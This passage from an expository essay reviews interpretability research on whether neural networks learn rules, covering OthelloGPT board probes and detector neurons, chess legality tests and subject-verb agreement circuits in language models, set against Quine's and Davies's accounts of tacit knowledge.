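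Vafa and colleagues also tried the force task on three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so they had explicit knowledge of the rule but did not recognise a case where it applied.

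### Legal moves in chess

Chess offers harder tests because its rules are more varied. A model that sees only a list of moves must work out the board and then find a legal move, which involves both the update rule U and the validation rule V. If the model sees the board, the task involves only V.

Balogh and Jelasity tested networks of the first kind with an opponent designed to make them fail. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. Testing every sequence is impossible, so their opponent picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against the 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97% of contests. None of the 24 networks in the study was sound. They prefer this test to compression and distinction because it needs no threshold, since one illegal reply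 disproves soundness. They don't require a model to give every legal move some probability, because theoretical results show that no learner is guaranteed to recover the complete set of legal sequences from examples.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a network that takes the board position as input. Its training data left out every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens, and the network was then tested on such positions and on stranger ones. Its moves were always legal on ordinary boards. They were legal 99.6% of the time on puzzles of the excluded kind, about 96–97% from shuffled starting positions, and 90.2% on boards with up to 15 white knights. All four illegal moves on the puzzles involved moving a pinned piece, which has to stay where it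 is because it shields the king from attack. A pure table of familiar boards would not contain these positions, so the network must use something that familiar and unfamiliar boards share.

General language models have done worse on unfamiliar boards. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) gave models written descriptions of 1,500 positions and asked for the best move. A third of the positions came from well-known openings, a third arose after ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces scattered at random. The table gives the percentage of legal answers.

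| Model | Known openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2 | 17.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 72.0 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0 | 79.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 |

Two newer models, at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same decline. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 99.8% on known openings to 48.4% on scattered pieces, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.8% to 28.0%. In some of Claude's failures, the answer ran out of space before giving a move. Excluding those, its figure for scattered pieces was 45.7%. These rates may not hold for the stronger models released since.

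### What a failure shows

Pleiss and colleagues argue that the rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who has internalised them might slow down on a strange board but should not break them more often. They cite an experiment in which people looked for checks on boards that used unfamiliar letters for the pieces. People took longer, but their error rate stayed below 1%. The standard is reasonable, but the people in that experiment had time to think, and nobody has tested people on the scattered positions.

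GPT-5 comes close to this standard when it reasons more. On scattered pieces, moving from minimal to moderate reasoning raised its share of legal moves from 35.0% to 87.6%, so its failures at minimal effort can't mean that it lacked the rules altogether. Chomsky would call this a gap between competence and performance. But the improvement may come from writing out a rule and checking moves against it, rather than from tacit knowledge. The model would then be guided by the rule even in Quine's strict sense, but its quick answers may come from something much less general.

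The remaining errors are concentrated in positions where the player to move is in check. These made up 54% of the scattered positions, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning moved illegally in 21.9% of them, compared with 0.9% of the others. Together with the results for pinned pieces, this suggests that the models handle the rules for moving each piece better than the rule against leaving the king in check. This looks like the sort of partial knowledge that Davies's account allows, but it may have a simpler cause. Moving a bishop legally requires attention to one diagonal, while protecting the king can require attention to the whole board, so a model that relies on many small local patterns would make the same mistakes.

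Some failures have little to do with chess. In one setting of *ChessArena* (2025), 47.3% of o3's answers were legal moves, 1.6% were illegal moves, and 51.1% were in a format that the program could not read. *LLM CHESS* (2025) attributes 62.1% of errors to unusable responses and 37.9% to illegal moves. It also found that models chose illegal moves even when given a list of the legal ones, so ignorance of which moves were legal can't explain those errors.

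A program can contain the rules of chess and still evaluate an impossible position as if it were legal, so doing this does not show that a model lacks the rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave several models a position with a white pawn on the first rank, where no white pawn can ever stand. Gemini 2.5 Flash pointed out the error, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two others returned an evaluation without objecting. The chess engine Stockfish also returned an evaluation, although its programmers wrote the rules of chess into it.

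### Whether a pass could rule out a table

If a network passed all of these tests, Block's machine would still match it on most of them, provided its programmers had recorded every legal game and no illegal ones. Its list would give the same continuations for two sequences that reach the same board, because the rules require it, even though nothing in the machine corresponds to a board. It would also pass the tests that use detours and hostile opponents. The inductive bias test is harder for a table of games because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged, but a table with one entry for each board would pass that test too.

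This hardly matters in Manhattan, because knowing the map is mostly knowing which streets leave each intersection, and a list of 9,846 streets contains all of that. Othello is different because each of its 64 squares can be empty or hold a black or white disc, which allows about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements. Even if only a tiny fraction of these can occur in a game, OthelloGPT's 25 million weights could not hold an entry for each one that can, so the model can't be using a complete table.

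A large collection of small patterns is harder to rule out. Compression shows only that different histories leading to one board have the same effect on what the network does, whereas a state for the flanking rule would require different boards to have something in common inside the network. If the patterns covered enough boards, the network would play exactly like one that had such a state.

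## What has been found inside networks that play Othello and chess

Researchers who looked inside OthelloGPT found that it keeps track of the board and uses the board to choose moves. The evidence mostly suggests that it relies on small patterns to work out the board from the record of moves, and the next legal moves from the board.

### Reading the board

The record of a game names only squares, so a network that represents the colour of the disc on E6 must have worked it out. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, never got its error rate below 20%. That was a poor result, because the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful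 probe, with one layer between the activations and the answer, got only 1.7% of squares wrong after the seventh layer. It got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how researchers had labelled the squares. Labelling each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

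The reason is that the same network predicts the moves of both players. Suppose some weighted sum of the activations is high whenever the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move. A high value then means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. A linear probe for "black" can't reverse its reading depending on whose turn it is. Its 75% accuracy is roughly what a probe would score if it recognised empty squares, about half the board on average, and had to guess the colour of every disc.

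Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural categories, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of this encoding in the network's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier moves to the current one. Some heads draw only on the mover's past moves, and others only on the opponent's.

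Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, and that the models' board features were very similar.

### Editing the board

To test whether OthelloGPT uses this information, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the activations in each until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. They then compared the N moves that would be legal on the board with that disc flipped with the network's N most probable moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it. Judged against the flipped board, the list had an average of 2.68 errors when the activations were left alone and 0.12 when they were changed. Each illegal move on the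 list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the list was perfect in at least 94% of cases.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the edits worked just as well. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a much simpler edit is enough. If x is the list of activations and p is the direction that their linear probe uses for "E6 is mine", they replaced x with

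x′ = x + αp

where α sets the size of the push. They could also remove a disc, by pushing towards "empty". The network also represents which discs the last move flipped, and Nanda and colleagues could undo a flip by subtracting that direction.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
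| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These edits are better evidence than the edits to facts in GPT-2 XL, because Meng and colleagues chose those edits for the answers they produced. Li and colleagues adjusted OthelloGPT's activations only until the probe's output changed, without searching for changes that would produce particular moves. The network's later processing determined which moves followed. Changing one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, and the network usually got all of them right.

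Li and colleagues got their best results by repeating the edit after each of the last five layers, because the next layer tended to restore the disc's original colour after a single edit. The lower layers and the earlier moves still carry information about the true board, and the network keeps using it. So the network works out the board gradually and keeps correcting it, rather than storing it in one place for the rest of the network to consult.

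### A board is not a rule

Knowing the board, which is the state of the game, is different from knowing the rules. Someone who has never heard of Othello could photograph the board after every move and have a perfect record of the discs without knowing which moves are legal. The rules are in V, the step from a board to its legal moves, and U, the step from a board to the next one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws a similar line between a model that tracks the changing state of the world and one that has a compact mechanism for the principle connecting many facts.

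OthelloGPT receives only moves, so to get the colours right it must do something that agrees with U. The edits show that something later in the network agrees with V, even on boards unlike any in training. But agreement with U and V is again only conformity, by a part of the network rather than the whole. The part that turns boards into moves could still work like Syst or like List.

OthelloGPT can't apply U one move at a time, as a person does, because by move 30 that would take 29 steps in a row and the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board at move 29 and change a few discs, because that board is complete only in the upper layers, which the lower layers at move 30 can't read. Nanda and colleagues were surprised that the network represents flipped discs at all, because it can't compute the current board by adding up the flips from each move in turn.

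### Pattern detectors

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated what the network does instead by examining individual neurons, of which each layer has 2,048. Roughly speaking, one neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is a reasonable guess about flipping, because a disc on A4 may well trap the discs next to it in that row. Trapped discs now belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "theirs" to the player about to move.

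But the neuron is sometimes wrong. It responds in the same way when the disc on B4 or C4 is "mine" and should stay so. In those cases the network reaches the right colours only in later layers, which correct the mistake. The neuron also works only in that place, and other neurons handle the same arrangement one row down.

Lin and colleagues found a similar arrangement where the network turns the board into legal moves. A move to the corner A1 can flank opposing discs along three lines, each with one to six of those discs before the mover's own, which makes 18 patterns. The whole board has 1,036. They looked for neurons that are active when at least one of a small group of these patterns is present, where every pattern in the group makes the same move legal. They found 610 with an F1 score above 0.99, where a score of 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Such neurons in three of the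 later layers covered 75% of the patterns.

Each of these neurons detects one or a few arrangements of discs around a particular square. The neurons also affect the network's predicted moves. When Lin and colleagues switched off detectors in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. The effect is small, as one might expect if several neurons support each move. In the last layer, switching off detectors raised the probability of the move by 15%, so the detectors there seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps to keep the predictions even.

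Some of what the network uses has no counterpart in the rules. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond to how many moves the players have made, whatever the moves were. Playing in a corner can't be legal in the first few moves and is more likely to be legal late in the game, so the move number helps the network predict moves.

Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts. If the network always worked out the board and then the legal moves, the right board should appear in an earlier layer than the right moves. From about move 30 on, the right moves often appear first. Late in the game most of the remaining empty squares are legal, so the network may be able to predict legal moves well from simple cues, such as whether an empty square has opposing discs around it. Edits to its internal board still work after move 30, so the network still uses the board and seems to have more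 than one way to reach the same answer.

### Describing half a layer and switching parts of it off

Finding detector neurons by hand doesn't show how much of the network they make up. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they built a decision tree, a flow chart that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether the mover has a disc on E2 or whether the last move flipped D1. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

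Even a good description of when a neuron is active doesn't establish what it does, so Singh and colleagues tested the well-described neurons by intervening on them. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced these neurons with the output of the trees that described them, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

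Their other test resembles the question about what Syst and List would forget. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees respond to the diagonal pattern. If the network relies on those neurons to recognize the diagonal pattern, it should stop predicting the move on boards where only the diagonal makes it legal, but still predict it where only the row does.

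Outside the sixteen central squares, the probability of the move fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the diagonal cases and 0.76% of the row cases, a tenfold difference. Over all 60 squares, the figures were 5.8% and 1.5%. Singh and colleagues think the neurons for squares near the centre have more in common.

The difference is clear, but these figures count only the most extreme cases. The average fall in probability for the outer squares was 6.2 percentage points in the target cases and 3.1 in the others, so the neurons for one pattern also contribute to the other. In more than nine cases out of ten, the network still gave the target move some noticeable probability after losing its supposed detectors. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved. The missing ones could be more detectors, perhaps ones that depend on more conditions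 than a four-question tree can test, or something more general.

### Where there is a common cause and where there is none

The flanking rule can be stated in one sentence and applies to every square and direction. Davies's account requires a causal common factor, and whether OthelloGPT has one depends on how general a rule is meant.

One narrow rule is that G1 is legal if F1 holds an opposing disc and E1 holds one of the mover's. This rule covers an immense number of boards, because the other squares can hold almost anything, and players can reach each board through many sequences of moves. If a single group of neurons is active on all these boards and helps produce the prediction of G1, that group is a causal common factor for the rule. Work by Lin and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues makes it likely that OthelloGPT has common factors for hundreds of such rules, although these factors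 overlap and probably have backups.

Nobody has identified a common factor for the flanking rule as a whole. The neurons that support H3 along a diagonal differ from those that support it along a row, and the neurons for H3 differ from those for A6. If the network had a single state for flanking, switching it off should affect legal moves everywhere, just as Evans's speaker would lose the whole language if she lost the axiom for joining. The results so far look more like her losing a few names. One could also test revision by retraining the network on a changed flanking rule, using only moves in one corner, and checking whether its predictions changed in the other three. If its knowledge consists of separate detectors, those predictions should change very little.

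It is easy to exaggerate the importance of the rules being local. Syst's 15 rules are also local, since it has one rule for "b" at the start of a string and another for "b" in the middle, and we still say that Syst knows rules. OthelloGPT is similar, except that its thousand or so local rules all follow from a general statement that a person can give in one sentence. OthelloGPT seems to lack anything corresponding to that statement.

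The condition that a square must be empty is different, because at least the detection of full squares does seem to have a common cause across the whole board. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played there, and attention heads in the lowest layer carry information about which moves the players have made. Lin and colleagues found that one of these heads passes on the square played one move ago and another the square played two moves ago. The same heads therefore serve every square. After this step, according to Nanda and colleagues, a probe can already tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy.

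The code for the board is also more general than the detectors that read it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the probe directions for the 64 squares are related and can be rebuilt from one set of numbers for each square, one set for each colour, and a single matrix that combines the two. The numbers for the squares also reflect the geometry of the board. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe of this kind that was 99.2% accurate with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 99.4% for separate linear probes with 98,304.

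The network's representations of "mine" on A1 and "mine" on E6 therefore have something in common, much as the sentences "Fa" and "Fb" share a predicate. A general mechanism for flanking could use such a code. But Lee and colleagues' result concerns how the network represents the board, not how it gets from the board to a legal move.

### Two sets of rules in one network

*MetaOthello* studied rules more directly by training single networks on games from two sets of rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, the legal moves for any given board (V) are the same as in ordinary Othello, but the way a move changes the board (U) is different, because a player who flanks a line of discs flips only the two at its ends. The same sequence of moves can be legal in both games for some time while producing different boards.

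The network represented the board in closely related ways across games. Researchers could edit its board in NoMidFlip games almost as well with probes trained on ordinary Othello as with probes trained on NoMidFlip. The Othello probes also worked on a more distant variant, in which players remove flanked discs instead of flipping them. In another experiment, two games had the same rules, but the names of the squares were scrambled between them. The network's representations of the two boards looked unrelated, but a single rotation of the activations lined them up almost perfectly. This is hard to explain if the network's board is just a by-product of which move names tend to follow which.

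The network also has a mechanism that keeps the two sets of rules separate. In a middle layer, a group of neurons produces a signal about the squares whose contents would differ between the games, and almost none about the others. An attention head in the next layer passes this signal on. The researchers tested the mechanism on game records that were legal in both games, measuring the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Without steering, 48% of that probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering the mechanism in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering it in the other cut it to 1%. Steering a different attention head in the same layer had no effect.

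This mechanism is more general than a detector for one square because it changes which game's rules the network follows over the whole board. Even when the moves so far fit both games, it makes sense to say that the network is following one set of rules and not the other. Quine asked for facts that would favour one of two grammars, but his grammars agreed on every sentence, while these games eventually allow different moves.

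But a mechanism that selects between two sets of rules needn't contain either set. The signal identifies the squares on which the games disagree, and it is stronger where they disagree more often. It doesn't seem to represent the one difference in the rules that causes all those disagreements, which is whether a move flips a whole line or only its ends. The network could store each rule's consequences for each square, along with a switch between them. The switch also matters in only a small minority of cases. When the researchers removed it, the network still put 96.4% of its probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%.

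### Probes for illegal moves

If the network had a general state for legality, a single probe might find it for moves all over the board. Cao and colleagues tried this in *From States to Dynamics*. They kept the earlier moves of a game fixed, replaced one move with an illegal one, and read the activations at that move. Some of the illegal moves were on an occupied square, some flanked nothing, and some would have been legal for the other player. A linear probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Another probe sorted moves into legal ones and the three kinds of illegal move with 78% accuracy, against 25% by chance.

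Each of these probes uses the same directions for every square, so the activations contain information about legality that isn't tied to any one square. None of the detectors reported by Lin and colleagues or Singh and colleagues is this general. But the evidence is only correlational, because Cao and colleagues did not push the activations towards a violation to see what the network does, and leave that to future work.

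There are also reasons to doubt that the probes detect the network's own test for legality. They read the activations after the illegal move has been added to the record, when the network is predicting the next move. The training games contained no illegal moves, so training did not reward the network for labeling them. The probes also did worst on moves to occupied squares, although occupancy is the simplest condition to check and the network computes it in its lowest layer.

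An illegal move may simply leave different traces in the network from a legal one. Cao and colleagues found that activations tend to change less than usual from one move to the next when a move is illegal, and that this signal works best for detecting moves that flank no opposing discs. Such a move also flips no discs, so it would change the board less whether or not the network represents it as a violation.

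### Chess networks

The results from chess are more mixed. According to the 2026 paper *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that Chess-GPT, a network trained only on written lists of moves, represents the board and uses that representation in its computations.

Balogh and Jelasity reached a different conclusion about most of the networks they trained. They tested the networks against several opponents, one of which always chose the legal move that most confused a probe trained to read the board from the network's activations. If a network picks its moves using the board that the probe reads, confusing the probe should lead to illegal moves. But against all 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent forced illegal moves less often than one that moved at random. For the standard network trained on 10 million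 games, it forced an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves. However, the probes read only the last layer, and a network might use the board in its middle layers and make little use of it by the end.

Some networks were trained to report the board as well as to predict the next move. This is a good test of whether representing the board is enough for a network to follow the rules. Against random moves, the ordinary networks made illegal moves in 95%, 85% and 67% of contests as the number of training games grew, and the networks with the extra training did so in 95%, 85% and 70%. Making the board easy to read from a network did not clearly improve how well it followed the rules.

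The best-known work on concepts in a chess network concerns strategy rather than which moves are legal. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero, a program that learned chess through self-play, without any human games, and found that probes could read human concepts from it. Having both bishops, for example, was clearest as a concept in the middle and later layers and emerged late in training. But AlphaZero's designers built the rules into it, so these findings don't show how a network could learn rules from examples.

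*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines how Leela, a strong chess network that takes the board position as input, arrives at particular moves. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. When evaluating that move, the network uses information about the squares White's bishop on d3 controls and the cover Black's rook on f7 provides. Both are relevant, but Leela gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. We can't tell from a single position whether the same mechanism would handle a bishop on another square.

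Leela may have more general parts. The same review reports that Jenner and colleagues found attention heads in the network that specialise in particular kinds of piece, and signs that it looks ahead. If one head handles bishops wherever they stand, it could be a common cause that explains why Leela follows the rule that bishops move diagonally.

Leela's design may make this easier. It has one token for each square, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a mechanism learned for one square is available for the others. In OthelloGPT the tokens are successive moves, so the same weights process each move in the sequence. That fits the finding that its most general mechanism passes on which moves the players have made.

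### Two readings of the evidence

One interpretation of these findings is that OthelloGPT has learned the game. It works out a board it was never shown and uses that board to choose moves, even when no legal game could produce it. Networks of several designs do the same, and a network that learns two games uses one board for both. On this interpretation, the detectors are how a network of this kind carries out the flanking rule. It has to check every square in a few layers, so it does many checks at once instead of repeating one check 60 times.

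A reader of the post by Lin and colleagues defended this view by suggesting that the list of detectors might count as an algorithm after all if a short description could generate the whole list. The reader compared it to a program that tests for legal moves, which might be a few lines of code that loop over the board. The processor running that code performs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated computations if they all happened at the same time. Another reader doubted that a network with OthelloGPT's design could do much better, since it would still need a copy of any general check for every place on the board.

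The comparison leaves out the common cause that Davies's account requires. In the program, one line of code produces all the checks, so changing it changes them all. The flanking rule does generate the 1,036 patterns, but if each detector has its own weights, changing one leaves the rest as they were. The detectors then share only the game that produced the training data and a short description that a theorist can write. Like the grammar that a linguist writes for Quine's native speakers, that description fits what is there without being a cause of it.

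Lin and colleagues prefer the other reading, that OthelloGPT has learned a large bag of independent heuristics, though they say they can't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* calls a general version of this view the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis". On this hypothesis, networks often capture real regularities, but their competence tends to be spread over fragments that are each reliable in their own area, with few principles that work everywhere. This reading explains the neurons that respond to the move number, the guesses that later layers correct, and perhaps the rare illegal moves. A program that applied the flanking rule would never make an illegal move, but a set of heuristics could fail on an unusual board that too few of them cover.

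The two readings differ mainly in what they call the mechanism. Both include the internal board and the detectors, and both are consistent with OthelloGPT having tacit knowledge of many local rules in the internal-state sense. The disagreement about the general rule is harder to settle because researchers understand only part of the network. About half of the neurons in layer 5 have no simple description, and switching off the detectors for a pattern usually doesn't stop the network from predicting the corresponding move.

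It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other networks. Lin and colleagues suspect that OthelloGPT is much larger than its task requires, which gives it room to have a separate detector for almost everything. A network of the same size can learn chess, which is vastly more complicated. A smaller network, or one whose tokens are squares, might have to reuse one mechanism in many places.

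## Whether language models know rules of grammar

Grammar seems to require the kind of reuse that OthelloGPT could do without. The subject of an English sentence can be any of thousands of nouns and can stand at almost any distance from its verb, so a network couldn't keep a separate detector for every combination. Much of the research concerns subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb must agree with the subject, "keys", rather than the nearest noun, "cabinet".

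### Minimal pairs and shortcuts

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. Researchers don't ask the model which is which. They give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and look at the probabilities it computes for the next word. The model passes if

p(are | The keys to the cabinet) > p(is | The keys to the cabinet)

A stricter version of the test also requires the model to prefer a singular verb after "The key to the cabinet", so that it can't pass by always favouring plural verbs.

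Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how quickly models improved at subject-verb agreement. In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues tested an early kind of language model on sentences from Wikipedia. It chose the wrong verb form in only 6.78% of them, but it did much worse than chance when the subject and verb were separated by four nouns that differed in number from the subject. Three years later, a small transformer was almost perfect on the same task. Other researchers replaced the content words with random ones to make grammatical nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Accuracy fell only slightly, so the models weren't relying much on which words usually go together.

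The best-known collection of minimal pairs, BLiMP, has 67 kinds of pair, with 1,000 examples of each generated from templates. GPT-2 scored 81.5% on it, and individual people score an estimated 88.6%. Zorro is a similar test with a simpler vocabulary, made for models trained on speech addressed to children.

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, showed that these tests require little grammar. They wrote simple rules based only on word order or the presence of a certain word. These rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and averaged 84.35% on BLiMP, higher than GPT-2's score. For one kind of pair in Zorro, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" is enough. In BLiMP's pairs for subject-verb agreement, the subject is always the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" works as well as the real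 rule.

The comparison slightly favors the simple rules, because Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a rule for each kind of pair after seeing the test, whereas a model has no information about the test in advance. The comparison therefore shows only that a high score doesn't rule out such shortcuts, not that any model uses them. A second comparison, which avoids this problem, used a program that predicts each word from the four before it, trained on the same child-directed speech as a small transformer called BabyBERTa. The program beat BabyBERTa on 8 of Zorro's 23 kinds of pair, though its average was lower (63% against 79%).

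Vázquez Martínez and colleagues prefer a collection of 519 sentence types from linguistics publications, each with eight sentences that share a structure but use different words. Someone who judges by structure should rate all eight alike. People's ratings within a type varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' ratings by 0.451 to 0.554. But the ratings of a crude model based on three-word sequences varied by only 0.331 on one way of scoring, and nobody would credit that model with knowing grammar, so consistent judgments are not much better evidence of grammatical knowledge than correct ones.

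Controlling a model's training text is more informative. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. These models still chose the right verb form in new sentences with many words between the two. The training text fitted "agree with the nearest noun" as well as the real rule, but the models did not follow the nearest noun in the new sentences.

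### Number inside the network

Researchers have also looked for grammatical structure in the activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning trained a probe to find the structure of a whole sentence. Grammarians draw a sentence as a tree in which a subject is close to its verb, however many words separate them. The probe transformed the network's activations so that the distance between two words matched their distance in the tree, and this was enough to reconstruct the trees.

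However, Millière reports that when researchers removed grammatical information that a probe could easily read, such as parts of speech, the network's predictions did not always get much worse.

Changing how a model represents grammatical number can change the verb form it chooses. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to read from an early language model whether the subject was singular or plural. On sentences where the model was choosing the wrong verb form, they nudged the activations until the probe's output moved towards the right number, and the model's accuracy improved. Karim Lasri and colleagues later erased information about number from BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and its subject-verb agreement got worse. They also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs.

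The first of these results matters for Davies's condition that the states involved must represent something. On an influential philosophical account, a state represents a feature only if the system uses it to track that feature and the state can sometimes be wrong. A state that usually tracks whether the subject is plural, and leads to the wrong verb form when it fails to, seems to meet both requirements.

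### A circuit for agreement

A circuit is a set of parts inside a network that together produce some behaviour. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers and about a billion weights. They found a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head for subject-verb agreement, such as using a plural verb after "The guards near the doctor".

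1. At the word "guards", ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 become strongly active. They respond to plural subjects, and are no more active for singular subjects than for words that aren't nouns. The circuit thus seems to treat singular as the default.
2. An attention head in layer 13 copies this information from "guards" to "doctor", the last word before the verb. The head outputs 256 numbers, but a single weighted sum of them carries almost everything that matters for agreement.
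3. At "doctor", eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the possible verbs. Some of them favour the plural "are", "were" and "have", while others push the opposite way.

Yao and colleagues measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. The average was 3.48, which makes the right form about 32 times as probable. They then replaced the circuit's activations with those from the same sentence with a singular subject, "The guard near the doctor", without changing the rest of the network. The preference became −2.29, so the wrong form was about ten times as probable. Changing "guards" to "guard" in the input would have moved the preference from 3.48 to −3.48, so the swap achieved 83% of the full effect. In another test, they removed the information about number by replacing the circuit's activations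 with their average values, and the preference fell by 78%.

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "near the doctor", and then tried it on others.

| What comes before the verb | Preference lost by averaging the circuit | Share of the full effect from swapping |
|---|---|---|
| The guards near the doctor | 78% | 83% |
| The guards that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
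| The guards that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guards | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

Activations taken from one kind of sentence could also control the verb in another, though those from sentences as short as "The guards" did so only weakly. This kind of test was missing for the edited facts in GPT-2 XL. The result is good evidence of a causal common factor in Davies's sense, because the same state has the same effect in sentences with different words and structures. In OthelloGPT, by contrast, the neurons that detect a flanked line near one corner do nothing near another.

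The circuit also kept working after most of the other changes Yao and colleagues tried, including new subjects, new verbs and an opening phrase such as "At the office". In "At the office, the guards near the doctor are", the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both singular, so matching the verb to either one would give the wrong form. But the circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guards near the doctor often". If the model handles such sentences correctly, it must rely partly on another mechanism. Even for the original sentences, a second attention head carries some information about number.

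Yao and colleagues chose some of the 18 neurons by hand and don't claim to have found the complete mechanism. Their three steps describe how the number gets from "guards" to the verb, but not how the attention head selects "guards" rather than "doctor", which is the part of the rule that depends on sentence structure. A circuit found earlier by Samuel Marks and colleagues partly explains this selection. It comes from a much smaller model in the same family and includes components that respond to the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. According to Millière, the model moves the subject's number to the end of that clause or phrase, where it can be used to choose the verb. The smaller model's circuits for different kinds of sentence also overlapped substantially.

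### The same behaviour from different parts

The circuit in Pythia-1B developed during training. Yao and colleagues examined saved copies of the model from different points in its 143,000 training steps. By step 2,000 it already got 99.0% of the test pairs right on the stricter version of the test, compared with 94.8% at the end. Between those points, the attention head in layer 13 replaced two heads in layer 15 as the main carrier of grammatical number, and the task came to depend on fewer neurons. In each of ten training runs of a smaller model, the most important heads at the end differed at least slightly from those at step 2,000.

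Quine's example used two groups of schoolboys with different grammar books. Here, a single network behaved much the same way throughout most of its training while the cause of its behaviour changed. On the dispositional view, its knowledge of agreement hardly changed after step 2,000, whereas on the internal-state view, the state that constitutes the knowledge was replaced. The model may still have had tacit knowledge of the same rule before and after, because Davies's condition requires one state to operate in all the cases at a given time, but that state can change over time.

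### One mechanism or several

English has other kinds of agreement. "These" goes with "keys", and "herself" goes with "the queen". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, asked whether language models use the same parts for all of them. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, they looked for the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of each kind of pair in BLiMP. (A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer outputs.)

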